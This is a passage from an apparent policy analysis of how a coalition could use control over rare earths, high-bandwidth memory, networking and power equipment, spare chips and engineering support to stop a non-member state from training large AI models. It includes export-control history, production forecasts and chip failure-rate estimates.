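China has its own chokepoint because it refines more than 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in powerful magnets for cars, wind turbines, missiles and precision machinery.

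In April 2025 China began to require case-by-case licenses for exports of seven rare-earth metals, and those rules are still in force. In October 2025 it added five more metals, along with processing technology and some battery materials. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that the October rules also covered products made abroad with Chinese rare earths, similar to the control the United States claims over chips made with American tools.

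China paused the October rules for a year after Trump and Xi met in South Korea. The United States suspended, also for a year, a rule that would have extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. China therefore gained a concession on export controls within weeks by threatening to withhold rare earths, while the United States has gained less from China on AI through its chip controls.

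On November 9, 2026, China extended its pause on new rare earth controls only until January 10 while it negotiated a longer trade deal, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). A separate pause on restrictions against the United States, covering minerals such as gallium and germanium, now runs until January 27 (Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026)). China will therefore decide on both pauses within weeks of the expected vote on the MATCH Act. Beijing had already denounced the chip bills in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026)).

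A coalition that excluded China would have to plan for retaliation. If it banned chip sales to a haven friendly to China, China could cut off rare-earth magnets for Dutch, Japanese or South Korean factories, and those governments would have to weigh a distant AI project against jobs at home. The threat should weaken over time, since other countries have rare-earth deposits and Pax Silica members are investing in refining, but new mines and refineries take years to build.

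If China were a member, its control over the supply of magnets would add to the coalition's leverage. A state with no interest in training AI could ignore a ban on accelerators, but almost any country that makes cars or electronics needs magnets.

### Does using chip leverage speed its loss?

Nvidia argues that the controls create the competitor they are supposed to prevent. In April 2026 Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026)). If Chinese developers build on Nvidia's chips and software, they remain dependent on an American supplier, and Huawei has less revenue to spend on better chips.

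Nvidia would profit from this policy, and in September it and AMD were lobbying the White House to soften the chip bills (Mills, 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*). The argument still deserves an answer, because Biren's revenue did jump after the controls tightened. Chinese technology companies had moved their orders to domestic suppliers. A ban on foreign chips guarantees customers for local designers more effectively than any subsidy can.

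China had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal by 2015, seven years before the controls, and it kept restricting H200 purchases after Washington allowed the sales. Selling chips did not restore the dependence Nvidia described. Sales would at most have slowed Huawei's growth, and only if Beijing had let companies buy freely.

The effect also depends on what suppliers withhold. A ban on chips increases demand for Chinese ones, while a ban on lithography machines limits how many chips Chinese factories can make. The machine ban also gives China a strong reason to develop its own machines, but that has taken longer than designing accelerators. So far the two bans together seem to have made Chinese firms more determined but not self-sufficient. Huawei's admission that it cannot meet demand is good evidence of this, since a company has little reason to advertise a shortage.

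A small haven has no chip designers or factories to protect, so using chip supply as leverage against it would do little to create a rival supplier. Doing so could still speed the loss of that leverage indirectly by giving Huawei a new customer.

### Trading the leverage now or holding it

McGuire wants the United States to keep its lead and close the remaining gaps in the controls. In a December 2025 article he estimated that Huawei was producing about 5 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia and would fall further behind. If he is right, the United States loses little by waiting, because its lead grows every year.

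The gap matters for a race between the two countries, but the number of chips China can spare matters more for a treaty. That number can rise even while China's share of world output falls. In the worked example, Chinese output doubles each year, which is slower than the largest clusters grow, but China can still equip a haven by 2028.

Chatham House, whose analysis applies more directly to a treaty, argues that someone will get around any single point of control. It recommends combining limits on the computing used for training, restrictions on what people can ask powerful models to do, and checks on who uses them through the cloud. These measures would make a coalition less dependent on controlling chips, but most would work on a haven only if it cooperated or rented its computing from a member. Chatham House also warns that controls work only as long as Washington or Beijing is willing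 to maintain them.

A coalition has good reason to bargain with China early. China has the most to gain from American chips and chipmaking machines before its own industry catches up, and its membership would do more than any other country's to close off the supply of chips from outside the coalition. If the coalition waits until Chinese factories can serve foreign buyers, it would have less to offer China and would need more from it.

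China has turned down most of the H200s it could have had, so an offer would probably have to include Blackwell chips or chipmaking machines. Offering machines would be a mistake, since China could keep making chips with them after leaving the treaty. Chips would be safer if delivered in yearly installments, with inspections before each one. A government that wanted to keep up would badly need the next delivery, but it could still use the chips it already had for one forbidden run, as the UAE could.

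The coalition would lose little by settling terms with China before it negotiates with small states, because its leverage over those states would last much longer if China joined the treaty.

The AI Overwatch Act could complicate such a bargain. Unless the final text allows exceptions, a ban on Blackwell sales passed in December 2026 would last until at least mid-2028. Until the ban ended, American negotiators could promise future deliveries but could not ship the chips China would most want.

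## High-bandwidth memory: a control on rival chipmakers

How soon China could equip an AI haven depends on memory as well as processors. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) projects that SMIC, Huawei's chipmaker, will be able to make several million Ascend dies a year, but finds far too little high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to go with them. The Chinese government also seems to consider HBM the more pressing shortage. In 2025 trade talks, it asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM, but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

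### Why a fast processor needs fast memory

HBM is a stack of ordinary memory dies, usually 8 or 12 high. The maker thins the dies, runs tiny vertical wires through them and bonds them to a base die that manages the flow of data. A packaging company then places several stacks beside the processor on an interposer, a piece of silicon with dense copper wiring. Data travels only a few millimeters along thousands of parallel paths, so it arrives much faster than it would from memory elsewhere on the circuit board.

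A simple calculation shows how much speed a processor needs. Nvidia's B300 can perform 13.5 × 10^15 operations per second on 4-bit numbers, and its eight stacks deliver 8 × 10^12 bytes per second. Each byte holds two such numbers, so the memory delivers 1.6 × 10^13 numbers per second:

13.5 × 10^15 ÷ (1.6 × 10^13) ≈ 840 operations per number

To stay busy, the processor must use each number it fetches from memory about 840 times. When a language model writes text for a single user, it uses each of its weights only about twice per word, once to multiply and once to add, so the processor is busy about 0.2 percent of the time. Operators avoid most of this waste by serving hundreds of users at once, which lets the processor use each weight many more times per fetch.

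Training on existing text also reuses each weight many times, so it depends less on memory speed. But developers now add a stage called reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers and learns from the better ones. That stage needs fast memory for the same reason that serving users does.

HBM makes up about half the production cost of an AI chip, according to Grunewald and Akula's *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026, South Korea's SK Hynix had 50 percent of worldwide HBM revenue, Samsung had 33 percent, and the American maker Micron had 18 percent, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026).

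### The December 2024 control

On December 2, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that sellers would need a license to send advanced HBM to China, and gave them until December 31 to comply. The rule covers stacks with more than 2 gigabytes per second of bandwidth per square millimeter. The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* estimated that HBM2, then eight years old, reached about 3.1. The rule therefore covers HBM2 and every later generation (HBM2E, HBM3, HBM3E and HBM4). An exception lets some American and allied companies use less advanced stacks at their own sites in China.

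American law already covered Micron's exports. To cover SK Hynix and Samsung, the bureau used the foreign direct product rule, as it had for TSMC's processors. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* explains that the same restrictions apply to Macau and to all 24 countries in the American arms embargo group, including Russia, Iran and North Korea, and that the bureau will normally refuse a license.

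The control covers only loose stacks. South Korea's trade ministry pointed out that it excludes memory already packaged with a processor, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Imposes Export Controls on HBM from China*. Separate chip rules cover powerful accelerators but not very weak processors. In late 2024 and early 2025, several Taiwanese companies reportedly attached Samsung's memory loosely to simple processors so that Chinese buyers could remove it. By September 2025 the companies' revenue had returned to normal, so Patel and colleagues, who had publicized the practice, thought it had stopped.

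*China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) reports that some Chinese companies were still getting HBM3 in June 2026 through foreign offices, partners in third countries and partly assembled systems.

### Seven million stacks in a month

The American government had signaled for nine months that controls were coming, and the rule gave buyers another four weeks. Patel and colleagues estimate that Chinese companies acquired 13 million stacks in all. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them directly, including 7 million in the last month.

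Huawei's 910C accelerator uses eight stacks, so one month of legal purchases contained enough memory for:

7,000,000 ÷ 8 = 875,000 accelerators

Even with some losses in packaging, that is nearly as much computing power as Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. Grunewald and Akula recommend giving almost no notice of future controls, even if that makes some allies less willing to cooperate. This is a real drawback, because two allied companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory.

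### CXMT's slow start

China's best hope of replacing the foreign memory is CXMT, the world's fourth-largest maker of ordinary memory (DRAM). In October 2025, DIGITIMES reported that CXMT had given Huawei samples of HBM3 and planned to mass-produce it in 2026. Industry sources cited in Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* later said the memory was still in testing and unlikely to reach mass production in 2026.

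The Investor reported that by September 2026 CXMT was making small quantities of the next generation, HBM3E, and that two Chinese chip designers, Alibaba's T-Head and Cambricon, were testing it. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) cites a Reuters report from October 28 that only 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's HBM3E worked, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. CXMT still expected to begin limited production within two months. One of Reuters' sources said the new memory performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3.

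Stacking makes high yields difficult because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. Suppose a maker adds each layer successfully 90 percent of the time:

8 layers: 0.9^8 ≈ 43 percent of stacks work

12 layers: 0.9^12 ≈ 28 percent of stacks work

These losses come on top of faulty dies. Wang and colleagues assume that 35 percent of CXMT's dies for 8-high HBM3 pass their tests and that 70 percent of the stacks survive assembly, which gives an overall yield of about 25 percent. If CXMT matched SK Hynix's overall yield of 70 percent, it could make nearly three times as much HBM from the same number of wafers.

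CXMT also has a commercial reason to make ordinary memory instead of HBM. Its gross margin was 87 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *CXMT Gross Margin Hits 87% in Q2 to Rival Memory Giants* (2026), and nearly all its sales were ordinary memory. A wafer of ordinary memory holds more than three times as much data as a wafer of HBM. Wang and colleagues still expect CXMT to increase its HBM production from about 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. They expect the Chinese government to insist on it.

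### How many accelerators the memory allows

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Grunewald and Akula's best guess in February 2026 was 7 million stacks from all Chinese makers, enough for about 600,000 accelerators. Epoch AI later estimated that CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, could supply Huawei with enough memory for 240,000 of its new Ascend 950DT chips.

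The forecasts differ even more for memory than for accelerators. A 950DT has four stacks instead of eight, so Epoch AI's figure requires only about a million stacks. Much of the gap comes from timing. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches its planned wafer capacity only at the end of the year and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished accelerator. Without those assumptions, its estimate would be four times as high.

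News from late 2026 favors the lower forecasts. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year*, reported on November 25 that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume yet. Huawei was shipping its own HBM but had not named its source, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it is Chinese. Unnamed industry sources in Newsquawk's *China's CXMT plans to mass-produce 12-high HBM next year* gave the highest figure for CXMT's plans, saying it was converting about 20 percent of its DRAM output to HBM. Wang and colleagues' figures imply that HBM would take about 9 percent of CXMT's wafers at the end of 2026.

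Huawei has not had to rely on Chinese HBM alone. The table breaks down Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 production (1.5 million accelerators) by the memory they use. In the last column, a 950 counts as 0.5 of an H100 and a 910C as 0.78.

| Memory | Accelerators | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Slower memory, with no HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
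| New Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Half of the accelerators are a model called the 950PR, whose memory is a fifth as fast as the B300's. Patel and colleagues had expected Huawei's output to fall in 2026 because they considered memory this slow unsuitable for leading models. Huawei instead designed the 950PR for work that depends less on fast memory, such as reading a user's prompt before answering. The control therefore made half of the accelerators worse without stopping Huawei from making more chips.

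The stockpile should run out in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei then used only Chinese HBM, it would make just under 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, about 1 percent of Nvidia's output.

### Why the control reaches a haven only indirectly

A haven has no factory to attach memory stacks to processors, so it would buy finished accelerators with the memory already in place. Nvidia's chips would be subject to the ordinary chip controls, so the memory control matters only if the haven turns to a rival supplier such as Huawei. In that case, the control limits how many accelerators the supplier can make and raises their price. Popa notes that Huawei and three other Chinese designers raised their prices by 20 to 50 percent in September 2026 as memory became more expensive.

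If each Ascend 950DT provides half the compute of an H100, a haven would need about 70,000 of them to perform 10^26 FLOP in twelve weeks. That is nearly 30 percent of the number Epoch AI thinks new Chinese HBM could support in 2026, and China's own developers want those chips too. A run of 10^24 FLOP would need only about 700 chips in the same time, which China could spare under any plausible restriction on memory.

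The memory control could delay the larger run somewhat. In the earlier example, China makes 2 million H100-equivalents in 2028 and could equip a haven by selling it 2 percent of them. Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei, plus the Chinese HBM it expects other designers to use, suggests a total closer to 1.5 million. Two percent of that is about 30,000, less than the 35,000 needed, so the haven would probably have to wait until 2029. The delay would be over by 2030 if Chinese memory makers expanded as fast as in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, since Huawei alone could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents.

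A haven outside the arms embargo group might also help its Chinese supplier evade the control by importing HBM and secretly passing it on in return for finished accelerators. The memory for 70,000 950DTs would cost about $100 million at the $15 per gigabyte that Epoch AI assumes for smuggled HBM, though Chinese buyers may now pay much more. A coalition would therefore have to watch memory sales to countries with no chip industry, where any large order would be suspicious.

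Having the chips would not guarantee a successful training run. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's accelerators but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers present. It went back to Nvidia. A haven with less experienced staff would probably have more trouble, at least until Huawei's software improves.

### What the control asks of South Korea

The United States cannot enforce the memory control alone, because Micron makes less than a fifth of the supply. Washington could threaten to cut off SK Hynix's and Samsung's supply of American machines, but Nvidia depends on those two companies for memory, so carrying out the threat would also stop production of American accelerators. Washington therefore needs South Korean authorities to watch the companies' distributors and foreign offices, where diversion is most likely.

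So far the control has cost South Korean companies little. In December 2024 the trade ministry expected a minor effect, because SK Hynix sold most of its HBM to Nvidia and Samsung's exports to China were a small share of its sales. Tsai reported at the time that Samsung was more exposed than SK Hynix. It had struggled to win orders for Western accelerators, and Chinese customers bought the HBM it could not sell elsewhere.

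Grunewald and Akula value the 7 million stacks from the final month at over $1 billion. At that price, all 11.4 million stacks that Samsung supplied would have brought in about $1.6 billion. Samsung's total DRAM revenue was $72.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026). Retaliation could cost more than the lost sales, because both companies have memory plants in China.

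A worldwide memory shortage explains the huge revenue. AI companies are buying so much memory that DRAM revenue rose 369 percent in a year, mostly through higher prices, according to Counterpoint figures reported in *중 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (박, 2026). Samsung can now sell to American customers the memory it once sold to China, and its HBM4 has been popular. Wang and colleagues think the shortage makes all three suppliers less willing to risk breaking the export controls.

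Distributors have the opposite incentive. Chinese firms pay several times the normal price for HBM through unofficial channels, according to Reuters' sources, so a distributor can earn far more by diverting a shipment than it could in 2024. The shortage has therefore made distributors less reliable partners for a coalition, even though it has made manufacturers more reliable.

A treaty would have to outlast the memory shortage. Wang and colleagues think the shortage could last through 2028, but Bloomingbit reported that Counterpoint has warned of a sharp fall in memory prices in the second half of 2027. South Korean companies with unsold memory would then feel the loss of Chinese customers more, just as CXMT was expanding. Park argues that Washington must offset such costs if it wants its allies to keep cooperating. For South Korea, that could mean long-term purchase contracts that hold their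 value when prices fall. These would be easier to negotiate now, while American buyers are desperate for supply.

South Korea could also help a coalition count accelerators. The notes on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website suggest HBM production as one place to start monitoring. If a packaging plant received 800,000 stacks and reported making 50,000 accelerators with eight stacks each, inspectors would ask what had happened to the other 400,000. Counting stacks would miss accelerators that contain no HBM, like the 950PR, so inspectors would still have to count processors.

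## Networking, power equipment and technical support for data centers

A haven that had accelerators with their memory attached would still have to connect, power and cool them. A cluster of 50,000 H100s, for example, could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 59 days. It would fill 6,250 eight-chip servers and use 70 megawatts, including cooling, about as much electricity as 60,000 American homes.

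| What else the cluster needs | Rough amount | Leading makers |
|---|---|---|
| Switches | 3,900 | Nvidia, Broadcom, Cisco and Arista (United States), Huawei (China) |
| Optical transceivers | Up to 300,000 | Innolight and Eoptolink (China), Coherent (United States) |
| Large transformers | 2 or 3 | Hitachi Energy (Switzerland, Japanese-owned), Siemens Energy (Germany), Hyosung (South Korea), TBEA (China) |
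| Generators, if the grid has no power to spare | 70 megawatts | GE Vernova (United States), Siemens Energy (Germany), Mitsubishi (Japan) |
| Cooling | 70 megawatts of heat | Vertiv (United States), Schneider Electric (France), Daikin (Japan), Envicool (China) |
| Spare accelerators | Up to a few thousand a year | Nvidia (United States) |
| Drivers and firmware | One copy | Nvidia and the server makers |

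### Switches and optical links

During training, accelerators constantly exchange results through switches. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, describe a Meta cluster with three layers of switches. The lowest connects the chips in a rack, the next connects the racks in a zone, and the highest connects zones across a building. If the haven copied this design and ran every layer at full speed, each chip would account for three links and five switch ports:

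Switches with 64 ports: 50,000 × 5 ÷ 64 ≈ 3,900

Transceivers, one at each end of a link: 50,000 × 3 × 2 = 300,000

A transceiver turns electrical signals into light and back. The haven could manage with fewer transceivers by using copper for short links or giving the network's top layer less capacity, as Meta does.

The United States and its allies cannot cut off the supply of transceivers by themselves. *GPU는 쌓이는데 연결할 게 없어…AI 시대 귀해진 '광통신'* (권, 2026) reports that Chinese companies shipped more than half of the world's transceivers in 2025 and that Innolight has 27 percent of the market. One American maker, Applied Optoelectronics, could produce about 200,000 a month in August, so the haven's whole order would equal six weeks of the company's output. But its customers already wanted 20 to 40 percent more than it could supply. *GPU ещё можно заказать. Оптику для дата-центров уже расписали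 до 2029 года* (Antipov, 2026) reports that by October suppliers had filled their order books until 2029. A haven might have to outbid other buyers or accept slower, older models.

American and Japanese companies have more control over the lasers inside transceivers. Silicon produces light very poorly, so the lasers use another semiconductor, indium phosphide. Semiconductor Today's *AI data-center expansion to drive monthly capacity of EML and CW-DFB lasers* forecasts that Broadcom, Lumentum and Japan's Sumitomo Electric will have 55 percent of the market for the main types in 2026. However, 许's *InP短缺将比内存更严峻* says that Lumentum and Coherent have most of the capacity for high-speed lasers, and that Lumentum was shipping over 30 percent less than its customers wanted. Supply was still tight in late November, according to Uko's (2026) *Inside the indium phosphide squeeze and the optical boom*.

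Washington could let Innolight buy these lasers on the condition that it refuse to supply havens. Innolight would have a second reason to comply, since it earned 61.7 percent of its revenue in the United States in early 2026. But the US Federal Communications Commission is considering a ban on imports of new Chinese transceivers, which would reduce that leverage. Li (2026), in *US optical transceiver ban risks slowing AI data center build-out*, also warns that Western suppliers do not yet have the capacity to replace Chinese ones. China began requiring export permits for indium phosphide in February 2025 and could retaliate by withholding them.

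Customs officers would be unlikely to notice diverted transceivers, because they fit in one hand and ordinary data centers and telephone companies buy them in huge numbers. An unknown company ordering 3,900 fast switches would attract more attention. American companies design most of the best switch chips, so the United States could control the chips under the same rule as accelerators, although Huawei offers a substitute.

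### Transformers

The cluster would need at least two large transformers to take power from high-voltage lines, so that it could keep running if one failed, and about 30 smaller ones near the servers. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) cites a survey in which large transformers took an average of 128 weeks to arrive, and those that connect power plants to the grid took 144 weeks. *Transformer shortages are straining America's power grid* (Dunlop, 2026) reports waits of up to four years for some orders.

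The United States would have trouble leading a transformer embargo because it imports about 80 percent of its own large transformers, from countries including Mexico and South Korea. 赵 (2026) reports this figure in *美国电网设备短缺加剧，变压器交货周期创历史新高* and expects new factories from Hitachi Energy and Siemens Energy to open only around 2028. Chinese manufacturers could also supply a haven that other suppliers refused.

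Withholding transformers would also hurt people who have nothing to do with AI. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University expect American transformer supplies to fall well behind demand as early as 2027. Trapnell (2026), in *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*, quotes their lead author, Yury Dvorkin, as saying that ordinary Americans "will pay more and get less", through higher bills and less reliable power. Tuddenham (2026), in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*, adds that a trade disruption would raise the shortfall to 25 percent. A small country under a complete ban would probably suffer more, because it would have fewer spare transformers and perhaps no factory of its own.

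The haven's government would decide who went without power equipment. It could move a transformer from a town to the data center, or put the data center next to a closed aluminum smelter, which might already have a grid connection several times larger than 70 megawatts. A ban could therefore leave hospitals with unreliable power well before it stopped the cluster.

The long wait for large transformers is more useful as a warning. Manufacturers build them to order, and they often weigh over 100 tons, so moving one secretly is difficult. A coalition could ask manufacturers to report large orders from non-members and then watch the sites by satellite. An order alone would prove little, because a national power company could honestly say it needed the transformer for homes and later connect a data center to it.

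### Gas turbines and other generators

If the grid had no power to spare, the haven would have to generate its own. Three companies make most large gas turbines, and all have long backlogs. GE Vernova's had reached 116 gigawatts by July, and the company was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Siemens Energy had waits of three years or more (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). Mitsubishi's backlog for large turbines was 35 gigawatts (Penrod, 2026, *Mitsubishi’s large-frame gas turbine backlog reaches 35 GW*).

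The haven's 70 megawatts would be about one three-thousandth of those orders. The haven could avoid the queue with used turbines, rows of diesel or gas engines, or Chinese solar panels and batteries. Elon Musk's xAI powered its Memphis site partly with portable gas turbines while it waited for a grid connection. The shortage has also brought Ansaldo, a smaller Italian turbine maker, back to the American market (Patel, 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*).

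Outsiders would easily notice a new power plant with large turbines, but they might overlook several dozen engines bought through different dealers, at least until satellites detected the heat. As with transformers, a ban on such equipment would affect everyone who uses electricity.

### Cooling, spare parts and software

Cooling equipment gives suppliers the least leverage. Companies in many countries can make pumps, chillers and heat exchangers, usually within months. Hospitals and food warehouses use similar machines. A country with a cold climate or a large river would need fewer of these machines. The plates that carry liquid over the newest accelerators are more specialized, but Chinese and Taiwanese companies make them too.

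Some spare parts are easier to get than others. Any electronics trader can supply power supplies, fans and storage drives. A haven would have to get a replacement H100 from one of Nvidia's customers or a smuggler, which might take months, while a customer with a support contract might get one within days. Diverted spares would be hard to notice, because operators everywhere return and replace faulty chips.

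Nvidia controls the firmware stored on its chips and the drivers that let a computer use them. It could refuse to provide software support to a state outside the treaty, but anyone with a copy of the software could send it there undetected.

The scores below are rough judgments on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

| Item | Concentration of suppliers | Ease of replacement | Harm to civilians if withheld | Chance of noticing diversion |
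|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Transceivers | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Large transformers | 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Large gas turbines | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Cooling | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Spare accelerators | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Drivers and firmware | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

A coalition would want to withhold something that few companies make, that a haven cannot replace and that civilians do not need. Only spare accelerators clearly meet all three criteria, and a ban on chip exports would already cover them. Network switches are the next closest fit.

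None of this equipment would give much leverage over a training run at the MIRI draft's ceiling. Such a run needs 350 H100s, which use about half a megawatt, and one large diesel generator could supply that.

### How many chips fail in a year

If the haven finished its cluster before the coalition acted, suppliers could still refuse to maintain it. The effect would depend partly on how fast the chips fail.

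Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists everything that unexpectedly interrupted one training run on 16,384 H100s over 54 days. Faulty processors caused 148 interruptions and faulty high-bandwidth memory caused 72, which makes 220:

220 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 9 percent a year

The percentages printed beside these counts imply 126 faulty processors, not 148. With that number the rate would be about 8 percent.

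Meta has since done better. On a later run with about 32,000 accelerators, Salpekar and colleagues recorded 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. The same two causes accounted for 30.3 percent of them. If each server held eight chips, the yearly rate was:

2.3 × 365 ÷ 1,000 × 0.303 ÷ 8 ≈ 3 percent

Salpekar and colleagues credit their work on particular faults and their quick removal of malfunctioning chips. A haven without spare chips could do the same work on faults, but it would be reluctant to discard chips that might be faulty.

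*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes a much higher failure rate of 30 percent of chips per year, based on Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. At that rate, more than 90 percent of Titan's chips would have failed within seven years. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyzes records of 19,319 of them and finds a first failure in only 4,220, or 22 percent. The comparison is not exact because some of the chips were in use for less than the full period, but 30 percent looks far too high.

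The table shows how many of the haven's 50,000 chips would still work if it never replaced any.

| Yearly losses | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent (Meta's later run) | 48,500 | 45,600 | 42,900 | 69 days |
| 9 percent (Llama 3) | 45,500 | 37,700 | 31,200 | 94 days |
| 30 percent (*GATE*) | 35,000 | 17,200 | 8,400 | 350 days |

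Even in the last row, the remaining chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in three and a half days.

The rates from Meta probably overstate permanent losses, because an interruption does not always mean a dead chip. *Leto* (2026) cites a study of 256 accelerators in which restarting the software fixed 73 percent of failures. But across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, restarting on the same hardware fixed only 23 percent.

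Other evidence suggests chips can last a long time. Accelerators in France's Jean Zay supercomputer run intensively for five or six years and then do lighter work for several more, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026). Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traces the popular claim of a three-year maximum lifespan to an anonymous source, and notes that Google says it has eight-year-old chips in constant use.

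Chips may not last as long in a badly cooled building. On the Titan supercomputer, cold air entered at the bottom of each cabinet, and the chips at the top failed more often. Newer chips may also be less reliable in some ways. *Leto* cites a study in which H100s had uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often as A100s, possibly because they have more memory.

### Why repairs matter more than spare chips

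An eight-chip server with one dead chip may be useless for a large training run, even though seven chips still work. If 3 percent of chips fail in a year, the share of servers with all eight working is:

0.97^8 ≈ 78 percent

If 3 to 9 percent of its chips failed in the first year, a haven that could not make repairs would lose between 22 and 53 percent of its servers. Technicians can avoid most of this loss by using parts from one broken server to fix others, but they need training and the right tools.

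Other components fail too. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM had hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month on its AI systems, and that the vendor had to repair many of the faults. If none of the affected machines returned to service, 22 to 46 percent would be out of use within a year.

Network parts would be easier to stockpile. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives Alibaba's monthly failure rates as 0.057 percent for links between servers and rack switches, and 0.051 percent for the switches. At those rates, about 340 links and 10 rack switches would fail each year in the haven's cluster. The haven could buy enough spares for a decade with the original order.

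A careful haven would also buy extra servers at the start. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a training run that used 60 servers and kept four more in reserve, because hardware failed almost every week. At the same ratio, the haven would have about 3,300 spare accelerators, enough to cover two years of losses at Meta's lower rate.

### Losing engineers and updates

Losing skilled engineers could slow the cluster much sooner than losing spares. In ordinary training, when one chip fails, the whole job stops and restarts from its last saved copy. Salpekar and colleagues found that at around 100,000 chips, something failed every 18 minutes and recovery took 10 minutes, so only 44 percent of the time was productive. Meta's engineers wrote software that restarts only the affected part, which raised the figure to 80 percent.

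A cluster half that size should have a failure about every 36 minutes. If the haven also took 10 minutes to recover, it would lose 28 percent of its time, and the 59-day run would take about 81 days. Chip failures at 9 percent a year would take three and a half years to reduce its computing capacity by as much. The haven might do better, since Meta's run on 32,000 chips was productive 95 to 97 percent of the time with ordinary recovery.

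Engineers matter most when a cluster is new. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese phone maker vivo, describes how the company's staff cut the daily hardware failure rate on a cluster of thousands of accelerators from 2 percent to 0.1 percent. At those rates, daily failures among the haven's 6,250 servers would fall from 125 to about 6. Once a cluster is running reliably, the work is easier to automate. During 54 days of Llama 3 training, staff had to make only three significant manual repairs.

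Some faults still need experts. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions to seven servers with unexplained numerical errors, and each investigation took between several hours and several days. Foreign engineers might keep helping a haven if it paid them enough, so a coalition would have to enforce the MIRI draft's ban on assisting forbidden research abroad.

Withholding software updates would work more slowly. *TrainMover* (2024) notes that training hardware needs frequent bug fixes, security patches and firmware updates. But a cluster that works today can keep running the same version, so the haven would mostly miss future improvements. Analysts cited by Fortune (2025) said software updates had made Nvidia's A100 two to three times faster than when it went on sale.

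A serious bug could do more harm. Salpekar and colleagues describe a firmware fault that stopped storage drives from saving new data. If the manufacturer refused to supply a fix, the haven would have to get a copy of it elsewhere or buy other drives. Foreign intelligence agencies could also break into an unpatched cluster more easily, unless the haven kept it off the internet.

Russia is a partial test case for the withdrawal of support. Nvidia ended its business there in October 2022, but Sber and Yandex still release models four years later. They have been able to use unofficial imports and Chinese models, so this does not show how well a cluster would run without outside help.

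### Compared with losing new chips

How much a haven would lose depends on whether it wants one forbidden model or a lasting place in the AI industry. The last row of the table assumes that world computing capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold each year.

| What suppliers withdraw | During a 59-day run | After 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare accelerators | 0.5 to 1.5 percent of chips lost | 3 to 9 percent lost | 9 to 25 percent lost |
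| Engineers and repair services | Up to about 28 percent of time lost | 22 to 53 percent of servers incomplete, if local staff cannot repair them | Most servers incomplete, if local staff cannot repair them |
| Software updates | Little effect without a serious bug | Some speed improvements missed | Larger improvements missed, and more security holes |
| New accelerators | No effect | Share of world computing down 60 percent | Share down 94 percent |

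For a haven that wants to compete, losing access to new chips would be far worse than losing access to spares. After a year without either, its share of world computing would have fallen by 61 to 64 percent, and the missing spares would account for only a few points of that drop.

Neither loss would take effect soon enough to matter to a haven that wants to train one model. Between 250 and 760 of its chips would fail during the training run, delaying it by less than a day. Withdrawing engineers might delay the run by about three weeks, or longer if the coalition withdrew them before they had found the early faults. Suppliers could prepare for this by requiring, as a condition of sale, that only their own staff do testing and repair in the first months.
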